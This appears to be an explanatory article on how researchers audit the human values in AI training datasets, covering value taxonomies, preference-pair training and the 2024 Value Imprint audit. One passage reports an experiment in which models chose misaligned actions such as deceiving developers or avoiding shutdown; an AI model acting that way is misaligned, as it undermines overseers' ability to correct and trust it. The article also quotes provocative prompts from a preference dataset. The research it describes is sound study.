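# Which human values AI training datasets contain, and how to measure imbalances among them

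## What it means for training data to carry values

Large language models learn from text, and some researchers now audit that text for the human values in it. They sort examples into categories such as "justice" or "well-being" and count how many fall into each. *Value Imprint* (Obi, Pant and colleagues, 2024), the best-known audit, examined three open datasets and found that most examples concerned information and practical usefulness, and few touched on justice, rights or well-being.

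In this line of work, a value is a consideration about what is good or important that a request raises or an answer expresses. This is looser than the everyday sense, in which a value belongs to a person. In *Values in the Wild*, Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025) similarly define a value as any normative consideration that appears to influence an answer to a subjective question. They judge this from the wording of the answer and make no claim about what happens inside the model.

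### Four families of value

The categories in the 2024 audit fall into four broad groups, and the dataset that Obi and colleagues labelled by hand contains an ordinary example of each.

- **Utility values** concern finding something out or getting something done. A user asks for the nearest place to get a flu vaccination. (Economists use "utility" for something else.)
- **Prosocial values** concern treating others well. A user with anxiety asks for help in feeling more comfortable around people, and the assistant offers it.
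- **Well-being values** cover health, happiness, security and peace. A user asks for the fastest way to lose ten pounds.
- **Civic values** cover justice, rights and duties to society. A dog owner asks why hitting the dog is wrong when hitting a games console is not, and the assistant replies that the law forbids it and that there are moral reasons too.

The categories overlap. The vaccination question and the weight question both ask for practical information about health, yet the annotators filed the first under Information Seeking and the second under Well-being/Peace. A low count for well-being may therefore partly reflect how the annotators assigned questions to categories, as well as what people asked about.

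### Three kinds of training data

Developers train a language model in stages, using different kinds of text at each stage. The longest stage is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token (a word or a fragment of one) in general text, much of it from the web. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports that the Allen Institute for AI pretrained its open model family of the same name on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, then "midtrained" it on 100 billion tokens of more selective material. The result is a base model, which continues text and does not reliably answer questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook, gives the example of a base model that receives a question about the capital of France and may continue with questions about other capitals.

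Pretraining text can still shape how the finished assistant behaves. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) pretrained several mid-sized models on text that differed only in what it contained about AI systems. They then gave each model scenarios with two possible actions, one of them misaligned, such as deceiving its developers or avoiding shutdown. The ordinary model picked the misaligned action 45% of the time. A model whose training text included about 1% of synthetic documents on well-behaved AI systems picked it 9% of the time. After both models had the same later training, and with a system prompt designed to encourage helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the rates were 34% and 9%. The synthetic documents closely matched the test scenarios, although the effect also held on questions for which the researchers had written no documents. This is good evidence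 that a small share of pretraining text can affect behaviour, but the experiment did not test how much the web's ordinary discussion of justice or kindness matters.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the base model to answer instructions by imitating examples, each of which pairs an instruction with a good answer. These datasets have grown a great deal. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues used about 13,000 prompts at this stage to train InstructGPT, the OpenAI model that set the pattern for ChatGPT (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022), while Tice and colleagues used 2.15 million conversations.

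During SFT, developers usually train the model to predict only the answers and not the instructions, a practice that Lambert calls prompt masking. This matters greatly for audits, because a dataset full of questions about human rights, each with an evasive answer, would mostly train the model to answer evasively.

SFT seems to mostly determine a model's position on contested topics. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) trained the same base model on two popular SFT datasets. Training on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with a chatbot, made the model's answers about immigration much more neutral, while training on Alpaca, a set of machine-written instructions and answers, made them more supportive of immigration.

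The remaining kind of data is the preference pair, which consists of a prompt and two answers, one chosen by a judge and the other rejected. Much of its appeal is that comparing two answers is often easier than writing a good one. For InstructGPT, OpenAI hired 40 contractors to write and rank answers. Ouyang and colleagues say this procedure aligns the model with the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly the contractors and OpenAI's own researchers, rather than with "human values" more broadly.

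The judge can also be another model. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) reports that the developers of OLMo 2, the predecessor of Olmo 3, had GPT-4o score candidate answers on helpfulness, truthfulness, honesty and instruction following. The answer with the highest average became the chosen answer, and one of the others became the rejected answer. Fairness and care for other people were not scored, so they could enter the pairs only indirectly, for instance through what GPT-4o counts as helpful.

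### How preference pairs train a model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses the pairs in two steps. Developers first train a reward model, typically a copy of the language model modified to output a single score instead of text, until chosen answers tend to score above rejected ones. Then the main model answers new prompts, the reward model scores those answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty keeps the main model from drifting too far from where it started, partly because the reward model's scores become unreliable on text unlike its training data.

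*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced DPO, a method that trains the language model directly, without a separate reward model. Training makes the chosen answer more probable relative to the rejected one, with most weight on the pairs that the model currently ranks in the wrong order.

Both methods train a model on the difference between the two answers in a pair. If the answers are equally kind, the model learns almost nothing about kindness from that pair, however many kind answers the dataset contains.

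The preference pairs do not fully determine how the reward model scores responses, either. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) describes two reward models that one developer trained on the same preference data, starting from different base models. Both models scored one-word answers to a question about the greatest thing ever. The one that started from Google's Gemma gave its highest scores to variants of "Love", and the one that started from Meta's Llama gave them to variants of "Freedom". An audit of the preference data could not have predicted that difference, because the data were identical.

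Training recipes have also changed since 2022, and RLHF is now one component among several. Lambert describes current recipes as many rounds of fine-tuning, with a growing share of reinforcement learning on tasks such as mathematics and code, where a program can check the answer and no one needs to state a preference. Some developers also use distillation, training several specialist models and then a single model to reproduce what they do. In The Next Web's *Research shows AI datasets have human values blind spots* (2025), Obi concedes that the companies behind the audited datasets may no longer use those versions.

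### What an auditor can label

Suppose a hospital pharmacist tells an AI assistant that a colleague entered a wrong dose, noticed an hour later and corrected it before anyone took the medicine. She likes him and does not want him to lose his job, and she asks whether she should report it. The assistant replies that she should file a report, since hospitals use near-misses to find faults in their procedures, and that she might tell him beforehand. It adds that she is in a hard position.

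An auditor could label at least four things here, and each would send the exchange to a different place in the count.

| Object of the label | Label for this exchange | Likely family |
|---|---|---|
| Topic of the request | Medication errors | Well-being |
| What the user wants | Advice on what to do next | Utility |
| Stance of the answer | In favour of reporting | Civic |
| Manner of the answer | Sympathetic, direct | Prosocial |

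An audit's result therefore depends on which of these it labels, and published studies differ on exactly this point.

Topic is the easiest property to label at scale. *Organize the Web* (2025) sorts a pretraining corpus of 200 billion tokens by topic and format. Topic labels show what a corpus is about, but a text can cover a topic without raising any question of value. Bhatia and colleagues contrast asking for the current immigration rate, which is factual, with asking whether to stop immigration altogether, which calls for a judgement. They use GPT-4o to classify each answer's stance on the topic as supporting, neutral or opposing.

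Huang and colleagues labelled the values expressed by the user and by the assistant separately in some 308,000 real conversations with Claude. These conversations come from use of the model, so they show how labelling works, not what a training set contains. They found no values on the user's side in 54.9% of conversations, compared with only 1.4% for the assistant's side. Much of the gap comes from the labelling rules. To protect privacy, they counted a user's values only where the user had stated them, while for the assistant they also counted values that its answer merely implied.

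An audit of training data by topic would miss the manner of the answers, because manner cuts across subject matter. *Feedback Forensics* (Findeis, Kaufmann et al., 2025) examined votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare answers from two anonymous models. An AI annotator judged the answers' traits, and voters' choices correlated somewhat more strongly with more structured formatting and greater length than with factual correctness. If that holds for preference data generally, a good part of what models learn from it is manner.

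Obi and colleagues assign one value to each exchange, treating the request and answer as a unit. This is simple and makes the shares add up to 100%, but a label can show that a value was at issue without showing whether the answer supported or opposed it. For example, one request in their sample asks how to make society less beneficial to women. The chosen answer complies, and the exchange still counts towards Civility/Tolerance.

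The labelling method can change how common a value appears. Empathy, for example, looks scarce when each exchange gets a single label but plentiful when each answer can carry several. In the sample that Obi and colleagues labelled by hand, with one label per exchange, Empathy/Helpfulness accounts for about 6% of exchanges. Arora, Schluter and colleagues (2026), in *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour*, instead label traits in each chosen and rejected answer separately, across four preference datasets that include the one behind that sample. Of the fifteen traits they selected for study, empathy yields by far the most pairs in which only one answer shows the trait, about 66,500 against 3,600 for justice. The two studies' figures are not directly comparable, since the definitions and most of the data differ. The empathy label is also unreliable. Human annotators who checked a sample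 agreed that empathy was present only 38% of the time, perhaps because mild sympathy is so standard in assistants' answers that people no longer notice it.

### From a count to a claim about a model

Inferring what a model will value from a set of conversations takes several steps, and an error at any step affects the ones after it. Someone defines the categories of values, and then people, or a classifier trained on human labels, assign them to the conversations. Counting the labels gives each category's share of the dataset, which only estimates how common the value is because some labels are wrong. Judging whether a share is large or small requires a standard, such as an equal split between categories or the mix of things users ask about. If nearly everyone wants help with booking flights (Obi's example of a typical request), a dataset dominated by utility values may simply match demand.

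Label counts are weakest as evidence for the last step, the effect on the model. Obi and colleagues say that a numerical imbalance need not make a model perform badly, depending on how people use it. They worry more that a few hundred examples about rights cannot cover the many forms that questions about rights take.

A value's share of the training data does not translate directly into the same share of the model's answers. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) built training sets from survey questions on which two demographic groups disagree, and varied one group's share of the answers from 0% to 100% in steps of ten. On questions covered in training, the models' answers generally favoured the group with the larger share more than the data did. When the models reasoned before answering, their answers were close to the mix in the data.

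## How the categories of value are drawn up

An audit can count only the values on its list. If the list has no entry for tradition, the auditor cannot discover that tradition is rare, because conversations about it end up under other headings. Researchers have taken their lists, or value taxonomies, mainly from what philosophers write about value, what people tell psychologists they care about, and the conversations themselves.

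### Seven categories from philosophy journals

Obi and colleagues began by searching nine academic journals, including *Ethics*, *Noûs* and *Science, Technology, & Human Values*, for the phrase "human value" on 31 October 2023. They sorted the results by relevance, collected 2,361 articles and removed 35 duplicates. They then excluded 158 articles that they could not get in full, 425 that were not research articles (short book reviews, for example) and 1,623 that did not discuss human values in a way that mattered for AI, which left 120.

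The selection therefore depended mostly on relevance to AI, which the researchers say they assessed using "informed subjective judgment." They also say they kept some articles that applied to AI only indirectly. Another team starting from the same articles would probably have kept a different set of 120.

They then labeled each article with the one human value it mainly discussed. They grouped similar values into broader categories, so fairness, rights and equity all became part of Justice. Finally, they checked that each sub-value belonged in its category and that the values in a category roughly fitted one ethical tradition. Wisdom and knowledge, for instance, both fit virtue ethics, which starts from good character rather than rules or results.

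This produced seven categories. The last column counts the articles that the published taxonomy cites for each one, 110 in all.

| Category | Family | Sub-values | Articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information Seeking | Utility | Efficiency, desire fulfilment, interest achievement | 7 |
| Wisdom/Knowledge | Utility | Discernment, excellence, creativity, skill, prudence, discipline, competence, diligence, fortitude, resilience, craftsmanship | 14 |
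| Empathy/Helpfulness | Prosocial | Benevolence, generosity, compassion, empathy, kindness, positivity, helpfulness | 8 |
| Civility/Tolerance | Prosocial | Civility, courtesy, etiquette, cooperation, confidence, restraint, modesty, humility, simplicity, calmness, patience | 11 |
| Well-being/Peace | Well-being | Pleasure, joy, life satisfaction, physical and mental health, nutrition, fitness, self-care, environmental sustainability, security, stability, order, peace, unity | 22 |
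| Justice/Rights | Civic | Human and animal rights, equality, impartiality, fairness, equity, access, inclusion, autonomy, dignity | 33 |
| Duty/Accountability | Civic | Non-maleficence (doing no harm), obeying the law, privacy, confidentiality, integrity, accountability, trustworthiness, reliability, responsibility, reasonableness | 15 |

Justice has the most articles and Information Seeking the fewest, but their order is reversed in the chatbot exchanges that the team later labelled by hand.

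Information Seeking owes less to the literature review than the other six categories seem to. Judging by their titles, at least four of its seven articles are about utilitarianism or related theories that judge acts by their consequences, and "desire fulfilment" sounds like a sub-value from that literature. But the category's description is about asking for directions to the airport, or for a recipe that uses what is in the fridge. The description also includes the fact that this category was the most common one in the preference data, so the team wrote or revised at least this entry after looking at the data. Revising categories this way is normal in this kind of research.

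The family column is one reasonable reading, because Obi and colleagues group the categories differently in different passages. Their abstract gives well-being and justice as examples of "prosocial and democratic values". Their discussion treats prosocial, well-being and civic values as separate kinds, and their conclusion returns to two kinds, "pro-democratic and prosocial". None of these passages makes clear which family Duty/Accountability belongs to. Counting it as civic raises the share of civic values in the hand-labelled sample from about 3% of exchanges to about 13%. Some sub-values also change category. Privacy belongs to Duty in the taxonomy but appears as a right under Justice in the findings, and diligence moves from Wisdom to Duty. Comparing studies by the seven categories is safer than comparing them by family.

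### Values on a circle

Psychologists start from what people treat as important in their own lives. In *Basic Human Values*, Schwartz, a psychologist at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, defines values as desirable goals that apply across situations, vary in importance and guide people's lives. He derives ten of them from three things that every society has to deal with: people's needs as biological organisms, the need to coordinate with one another, and the survival and welfare of groups. Nine of the ten fall into four groups:

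- openness to change: self-direction (independent thought and action) and stimulation (novelty and challenge)
- self-enhancement: achievement (success by social standards) and power (status and control over people or resources)
- conservation: security, conformity (restraint from upsetting others or breaking norms) and tradition
- self-transcendence: benevolence (the welfare of people one is close to) and universalism (tolerance and concern for all people and for nature)

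The tenth, hedonism, lies between openness to change and self-enhancement.

Schwartz arranges the ten values in a circle. Neighbouring values have similar aims, and opposite values tend to conflict. For example, pursuing one's own success can get in the way of helping others, and a taste for novelty undermines respect for custom. The arrangement leads to testable predictions. If an attitude correlates most strongly with one value, its correlation with the others should weaken step by step in both directions around the circle. Schwartz reports evidence for the structure from 67 countries.

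Schwartz also checked whether the list of ten values had missed any. Researchers in 18 countries chose survey items that mattered in their own cultures, assigned each to one of the ten values, and then added them to the survey. The items correlated as expected, and no eleventh value emerged. This is decent evidence that the list is complete, though Schwartz concedes that nobody can test this definitively.

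The circle can be divided into more or fewer than ten values. Schwartz compares it to the spectrum of colours, on which people can draw the boundaries in different places. In *Refining the Theory of Basic Individual Values* (2012), Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues divided it into 19 values. For example, they split self-direction into thought and action, and security into personal and societal. They also added humility and "face", the wish to maintain one's public image and avoid humiliation. To test the new list, they gave 6,059 people in ten countries short descriptions of other people's goals and asked how similar each person described was to themselves. Statistical analysis of the answers supported 19 distinct values and, for the most part, their predicted order around the circle.

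In earlier surveys, answers about health did not group reliably with either kind of security, and Schwartz and colleagues suggest that health may be a separate value whose meaning differs between cultures. An auditor using the 19 values would therefore have trouble classifying the many questions people ask chatbots about diet and illness, which have an obvious place in the seven-category list.

The circle has no category for wanting information, either. Curiosity counts towards self-direction of thought, which the refined theory defines as the freedom to cultivate one's own ideas and abilities. Wisdom, meaning mature understanding, counts towards tolerance. The theory covers the principles that guide people's lives, and few people would include wanting practical information, such as where the nearest clinic is, among theirs.

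Schwartz built the theory to describe people, who rank their values. Researchers have adapted it to text, although a single sentence does not contain a ranking. *Do Schwartz Higher-Order Values Help Sentence-Level Human Value Detection?* (Yeste and Rosso, 2026) uses 74,000 English sentences, each labeled with the values it expresses, if any, from a list of 19. Unlike the labels in the 2024 audit, these also record whether the sentence presents each value as attained or constrained.

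Moral foundations theory is narrower because it covers only what people regard as right and wrong, so it has no category for ambition, pleasure or curiosity. It traces people's moral attitudes to five intuitions: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. *MoVa* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2025) gathers 16 datasets that people had labelled under this theory, the ten-value version of the circle and two other frameworks. In one example, people labelled a tweet telling parents to teach their children to obey the law as authority. The seven categories would presumably put the tweet under Duty, which has obeying the law as a sub-value. They have no obvious place for loyalty to a group or the feeling that something is sacred.

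### Letting a language model name the values

Huang and colleagues did not use a prepared list of values. They took 700,000 conversations with Claude from one week in February 2025 and had a Claude model discard those in which the answer rested mainly on facts. The model discarded questions about the capital of France or how photosynthesis works, for example, but kept requests for a two-week Italian itinerary or advice on changing careers. About 44% of the conversations remained.

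Another Claude model then read each remaining conversation and named the values in the assistant's messages, in one to four words each. Its instructions were to look for places where the assistant supported the user's values, raised considerations of its own, or redirected a request in a way that implied a value. For example, if a user complains that their job is not the one they signed up for, and the assistant suggests treating it as a chance to build new skills, the answer would be labeled "professional growth".

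This gave 3,307 different labels. The researchers converted each label into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and used k-means, a standard algorithm, to group labels with similar embeddings. This produced 266 small groups within 26 larger ones, which fall under five top-level groups: Practical, Epistemic (about knowledge and reasoning), Social, Protective and Personal. The researchers edited the groups' names and descriptions by hand.

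The main advantage of this method is detail. Autonomy, a single sub-value in the 2024 taxonomy, appears here as personal, team, patient and learner autonomy, and an assistant could handle one of these well and another badly. The method can also pick up values that nobody would have thought to include. Huang and colleagues found rare labels such as "amorality" and "sexual exploitation", which are unlikely to come from ethics journals and which helped them identify possible jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards). The resulting taxonomy also seems to leave out little, since every value on Schwartz's list appears to have a counterpart in it.

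These categories reflect researchers' choices as well as the data. Researchers decided what counted as a value when they wrote the instructions, and they chose which conversations to exclude. They also used Claude to judge Claude, and Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their labelling model may be predisposed to find helpfulness because its own training stressed it. Human reviewers accepted the extracted values 98.8% of the time, but agreeing with a plausible label is much easier than arriving at the same label independently. Chen and colleagues left out any framework derived from machine-written text because they were concerned about this problem.

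An extracted taxonomy is less practical for auditors because a new dataset or labelling model would probably yield a somewhat different list. Anyone comparing two datasets has to fix the categories first, which turns the extracted taxonomy into a fixed list like the other two.

### The same exchanges under each scheme

Two of the exchanges below come from the sample that Obi and colleagues labelled by hand, and the third is invented. The first two rows of the seven-category column show the annotators' labels. The other labels in the table are based on the published definitions, and another labeller could reasonably choose differently.

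| Exchange | Seven categories | Circle of 19 values | Values named by a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| A user asks which branch of the military has the most personnel. The assistant gives a figure for the US military as a whole. | Wisdom/Knowledge | None, or at most self-direction of thought | None: the filter removes the exchange |
| A user wants to rob their dentist. The assistant replies that this is a bad idea and a crime. | Duty/Accountability | Conformity to rules, personal security | Harm prevention, respect for the law |
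| A son does not want to take over the bakery that his father and grandfather ran. The assistant suggests telling his father soon, and kindly. | Empathy/Helpfulness, or perhaps Civility/Tolerance | Tradition, self-direction of action, benevolence | Filial piety, personal autonomy, honest communication |

The military question matters most for an audit because questions like it are so common. A dataset made up entirely of them would produce three different results, each correct by its own definitions. It would look full of wisdom under the seven categories and almost empty of values on the circle, and the extraction method would remove all of it before labelling.

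The three schemes overlap most on the robbery example, where all of them can record that the answer appeals to law or safety. Huang and colleagues also record separately whether the assistant supports or resists what the user wants.

In the bakery example, the seven categories capture the tone of the advice but miss most of the dilemma. An annotator could file the exchange under Justice/Rights, which includes autonomy as a sub-value, but no category covers the father's side. The circle handles this case best because it includes both tradition and self-direction and places them in opposition. The extraction method should also do well, since "filial piety" and "personal autonomy" are both labels that turned up in the Claude conversations.

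### Is looking something up a value?

The 2024 audit's main result depends on whether Information Seeking is a value or an activity, because that category alone accounts for 37% of the hand-labelled exchanges. There is a good case that it is an activity. Schwartz defines a value as an abstract goal that applies across situations, whereas a person asks for the nearest flu vaccination once, probably for the sake of their health. When Huang and colleagues looked for users' values, they told the labelling model not to count requests for facts or technical help, even on topics related to values. Obi and colleagues themselves distinguish Information Seeking from the other categories by its urgency, specificity and need for accuracy, which are all features of a request.

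They reply that a taxonomy for AI should fit what people do with AI. Language models process information, so a list that leaves information out would miss most of the interaction. They also regard Schwartz's values as too broad for this purpose. This is a fair defence of using the category to describe datasets, but it does not show that Information Seeking is the same kind of thing as justice.

The Wisdom/Knowledge category is easier to justify, since many philosophers hold that knowledge is good in itself. But the annotators also put the question about military personnel in this category, though it is closer to trivia than to wisdom.

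The underlying problem is that the seven categories mix the purpose of a conversation with the values at stake in it. A tenant who asks for a legal aid office's phone number to fight an eviction is seeking information, but the request also involves their rights, and the annotator must pick one category. Separate labels for purpose and value would solve this and make the headline finding more informative. It is unsurprising that most requests are for information, but a finding that few of those requests involve anyone's rights would reveal more about the data.

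Obi and colleagues also argue, less convincingly, that Schwartz's theory has nothing like their Civility/Tolerance and Duty/Accountability categories. His definition of universalism includes tolerance. Surveys based on the theory measure conformity partly through politeness, and the refined version includes both compliance with rules and being dependable. However, the theory doesn't cover the duties of people who build technology, which the 2024 taxonomy places under Duty.

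### Sources in English, mostly Western

Obi and colleagues admit that their journals lean towards Western values, and they expect their classifier to do worse on data from elsewhere. They required articles to be in English, but this excluded none, presumably because the journals they had chosen already published in English. They respond that the taxonomy is flexible, so other researchers can add sub-values from other cultures under the existing headings.

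Only some additional values fit the existing categories. Hospitality fits easily under Empathy/Helpfulness, but religious purity and respect for ancestors have no natural heading, and forcing either into Civility would hide it in the totals. Power has no natural heading either, though it is hardly a foreign value. The audit's findings include wealth under Well-being, but control over other people appears nowhere. The gap may not distort the totals much for these particular datasets, which Obi and colleagues themselves describe as Western in focus. However, nobody can tell from the audit, because it had no way to count values missing from its categories.

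Schwartz's list has much better support across cultures, although there is less evidence for the finer version, which has 19 values. About two thirds of the participants in the test of that version were students, and the ten countries sampled were mostly European, with none in Africa, Latin America, or South or East Asia. Huang and colleagues included conversations in languages other than English but summarised every value in a few English words, which they say may under-represent other cultures' perspectives.

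### One dominant value

In the 2024 taxonomy, Obi and colleagues assign one dominant value to each journal article and later to each exchange. For example, they cite the article "Liberty, security, and fairness" under Well-being/Peace, the category that includes security, so its classification does not record liberty or fairness. For the exchanges, they acknowledge that preferences often involve several values and that choosing the dominant one is subjective.

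Chen and colleagues reject the rule and allow each text any number of labels, including none, because moral considerations tend to occur together. One of their experiments suggests that knowing whether a text involves loyalty or fairness, for example, helps predict whether it involves authority, and a single label would lose that information. They had a language model label texts for the five moral foundations, either in five separate requests or all at once. The model's labels agreed better with the human labels when it assigned them all at once. On Reddit comments, the score for authority rose from 0.21 to 0.43, where 1 would be perfect. The results from separate requests also improved when the researchers told the model which of the other four foundations it had already found in the text.

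When labellers can assign several values to one example, a labeller who applies one value too readily inflates its count without reducing any other. This still seems better than allowing only one label for an audit whose main claim is that some values are scarce, because a single label would undercount any value that is usually secondary to another.

### Whose values, and by what definition

A broader complaint is that AI researchers rarely say what they mean by values. Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, read 94 papers on aligning AI with human values. They judged that 79% neither defined nor described values, 82% used preferences as a stand-in for them, and 91% did not say whose values they meant. They want more "thick" descriptions, an anthropologists' term for accounts of what a value means to particular people in a particular setting.

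These figures need some caution because Smart and colleagues found the papers by following citations to four well-known works, most of them about training models on human preferences, which made a high share of preference-based papers likely. Their labels were also not very consistent. They report overall agreement of around 85%, but their question-by-question figures average about 70%. Even people who study the question evidently find it hard to decide what counts as a definition of value. Pairs of readers agreed 75% of the time on whether a paper defines value at all, but after correcting for chance, their agreement was only 0.25 on a scale where 0 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect agreement.

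Part of the criticism does not apply to value audits. Obi and colleagues define their categories, and they examine the choice between two answers for values rather than treating it as a value in itself. Smart and colleagues recommend more scrutiny of what preference datasets contain. They also quote Huang and colleagues' working definition of values, priorities that guide how a system answers, as one alternative to economic theory.

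They are more critical of Schwartz, objecting that his theory treats values as universal, fixed and held by individuals, while ethnographic research finds that values shift with the situation. That is a reasonable concern about applying the theory to text, where annotators often have only the situation to judge by. They also call the theory "ultimately monistic", meaning that it reduces all values to one, on the ground that people settle conflicts by ranking their values. This seems wrong, because a person who ranks security above novelty still holds both values, and his circle of values depends on conflicts between values.

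The seven categories reflect what people wrote about in nine English-language journals and what one research team thought mattered for AI, which raises the question of whose values an audit measures. Obi and colleagues say that a different taxonomy might lead to a different reading of the same data, and they ask readers to treat the labels as pointers rather than absolutes. They also warn that their categories will not work for preference data about code or mathematics.

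## The audit of three datasets with seven value categories

Obi and colleagues labelled a sample of conversations by hand using their seven value categories, then trained a classifier on those labels and ran it on three public datasets.

The largest dataset, hh-rlhf, comes from Anthropic. People read a conversation with two possible answers from a language model and picked the one they found more "helpful and harmless," the phrase behind the dataset's name. By the time of the audit, it had at least 109,200 downloads, and developers had used it to train or fine-tune more than 156 models. WebGPT Comparisons comes from OpenAI's work on a model that answers questions using a web browser. Alpaca GPT-4-LLM pairs written instructions with answers from GPT-4.

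| Dataset | Year | Text that the audit labelled | Items |
|---|---|---|---|
| hh-rlhf | 2022 | Each conversation twice, once with the chosen answer and once with the rejected one | 338,704 |
| WebGPT Comparisons | 2021 | The question and the first of its two answers | 19,578 |
| Alpaca GPT-4-LLM | 2023 | The instruction and its answer | 52,002 |

The audit covered both sides of a comparison only for hh-rlhf. For WebGPT Comparisons, Obi and colleagues kept only the first answer, whether or not people had preferred it. The part of Alpaca they used has no comparisons because it is instruction data for supervised fine-tuning. They call all three "RLHF datasets", but the results for WebGPT and Alpaca describe the questions and answers, not which answers people preferred.

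### Labelling 6,501 exchanges by hand

The five annotators were the researchers themselves. Four had graduate-level education in fields such as ethics, computer science and design, and one was an undergraduate. They came from India, Nigeria, Pakistan and the United States. They drew 6,501 exchanges at random from hh-rlhf and held several rounds of discussion and trial labelling. Then all five independently labelled the same 200 exchanges to see how often they agreed.

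They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for matches that would occur by luck:

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

Here Dₒ is how often two annotators' labels for the same exchange differ, and Dₑ is how often they would differ if someone shuffled the labels at random. An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The team's alpha was 0.85. If the 200 exchanges had the same mix of categories as the full sample, shuffled labels would match about 25% of the time, and an alpha of 0.85 would mean two annotators chose the same label about 89% of the time.

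That is high for a subjective task. *Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?* (2026) offers a rough comparison with less-prepared annotators. Twelve people received a short introduction to Schwartz's ten values and a reference guide, and chose the most prominent value in each of 1,000 Russian texts, with two people per text. The two agreed on 62% of the texts, and their chance-corrected agreement was 0.58. Yet for 95% of the texts, at least one of them chose the reference label, which two language models had agreed on. So texts often had more than one plausible main value, and people differed over which to put first.

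The Purdue team had drawn up the categories and discussed the difficult cases beforehand, so its score shows that a trained group can apply them consistently, but not that newcomers would reach the same labels from the written definitions. The test also contained few examples of the rare categories. A typical 200 exchanges from this dataset would include about six concerning justice and about twelve each concerning empathy and well-being, so the annotators could have disagreed badly about justice without changing the overall score much.

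After the test, each annotator labelled an assigned share of the sample. The team met regularly to check one another's work and settled remaining disagreements by discussing them, changing the codebook or asking a third annotator.

| Category | Exchanges | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Information Seeking | 2,403 | 36.96% |
| Wisdom/Knowledge | 1,999 | 30.75% |
| Duty/Accountability | 619 | 9.52% |
| Civility/Tolerance | 495 | 7.61% |
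| Empathy/Helpfulness | 396 | 6.09% |
| Well-being/Peace | 386 | 5.94% |
| Justice/Rights | 203 | 3.12% |

The two utility categories together cover 68% of the sample. This is the most reliable number in the audit because people read the exchanges and no classifier was involved.

Most of the examples that Obi and colleagues print for Duty, Civility and Justice look like attempts to provoke the assistant. Under Duty, a user wants to rob a dentist. Under Civility, a user compares Latinos to rats and asks what other animals they are like, and the assistant declines. Under Justice, a user asks how to buy a slave, and the assistant replies, "Are you sure you want to do that?" For a safety test in *Alignment Quality Index (AQI)*, Borah, Sharma and colleagues (2025) took harmful questions from the dataset, including one about sabotaging a car to cause an accident.

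If these examples are typical, many of the exchanges counted as civic show an assistant responding to a provocation. Far fewer may show it advising someone whose own rights are at stake, such as a worker whose employer has withheld wages. The 3% for Justice would then overstate how much material the dataset has on sincere questions about rights.

The annotators also found objectionable chosen answers. In the exchange about making society less beneficial to women, the chosen answer proposes to "change the definition of what it means to be a woman" and call women "Wombo". Obi and colleagues warn that such answers could perpetuate harm if developers train a reward model on them. They mention "several instances" without giving a count, so it is hard to judge how serious the problem is. An answer is also "chosen" only in the sense that someone preferred it to one alternative, which may have been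 worse. Still, the example is a good reason to read a preference dataset before training on it.

### Training the classifier

Obi and colleagues had too many items to label by hand, about 400,000, so they trained RoBERTa, an older and fairly small language model well suited to sorting text into categories. They used 80% of the hand-labelled exchanges for training and held back 20%, about 1,300, for testing. They trained the model on the data for up to eight passes, ending early if results on held-out text stopped improving.

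The uneven mix of categories makes this harder. A classifier that answered "Information Seeking" every time would be right 37% of the time while missing every exchange about justice. To discourage this, the researchers gave each category a weight in the loss, the quantity that training tries to make small:

Loss = (1/N) · Σᵢ w(yᵢ) · [−log p(yᵢ | xᵢ)]

N is the number of training exchanges, xᵢ is the text of one exchange, and yᵢ is the label that a person gave it. p(yᵢ | xᵢ) is the probability that the classifier assigns to that label. The term in square brackets is a penalty that is close to 0 when this probability is close to 1 and grows as the probability falls. The weight w(yᵢ) multiplies the penalty and is larger for rare categories.

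Obi and colleagues computed the weights with a standard software function, whose usual "balanced" setting divides the total number of exchanges by seven times the number in the category. With that setting, Justice would get a weight of about 4.6 and Information Seeking about 0.4. If the classifier gives the correct label a probability of one half, the penalty before weighting is 0.69. After weighting, it would be about 3.2 for an exchange about justice, roughly twelve times the 0.27 for a request for information.

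The researchers also used weighted random sampling to choose the exchanges in each training batch, another common way to give rare categories more influence. Both techniques help a classifier recognise rare categories, but they can also change how often it assigns them, which is a drawback when the purpose is to count them.

For each category, the table gives the approximate weight under the balanced setting, the number of test exchanges to expect from a random split, and the classifier's F1 score. F1 combines precision and recall, and is high only when both are high. Precision is the share of assigned labels that are correct, and recall is the share of correct labels that the classifier assigned.

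| Category | Weight | Test exchanges (expected) | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information Seeking | 0.39 | 481 | 0.831 |
| Wisdom/Knowledge | 0.46 | 400 | 0.815 |
| Duty/Accountability | 1.50 | 124 | 0.813 |
| Civility/Tolerance | 1.88 | 99 | 0.808 |
| Empathy/Helpfulness | 2.35 | 79 | 0.629 |
| Well-being/Peace | 2.41 | 77 | 0.649 |
| Justice/Rights | 4.58 | 41 | 0.883 |

Overall, as Obi and colleagues report, the classifier matched the human label on 80% of the test exchanges.

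They attribute the low scores for Empathy and Well-being to a shortage of examples and expect more data to help. More data might well help, but a shortage cannot fully explain the scores, because Justice scored highest with about half as many examples. A more likely reason is that some categories are easier to recognise than others. Exchanges about slavery or cruelty to animals use distinctive words, whereas requests for help with anxiety or weight loss read much like other requests for advice. The human annotators may have had the same difficulty. The Justice score is also less certain than its three decimal places suggest, because it is based on around 40 exchanges.

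After running the classifier on the full datasets, the researchers checked 500 of its labels by hand and judged 84% correct. With a random sample of that size, the true figure would probably be between about 81% and 87%. However, they don't break the figure down by dataset or category. A sample of 500 would contain very few exchanges labelled as Justice, and overall accuracy could be this high even if the labels for one of the smaller datasets were poor.

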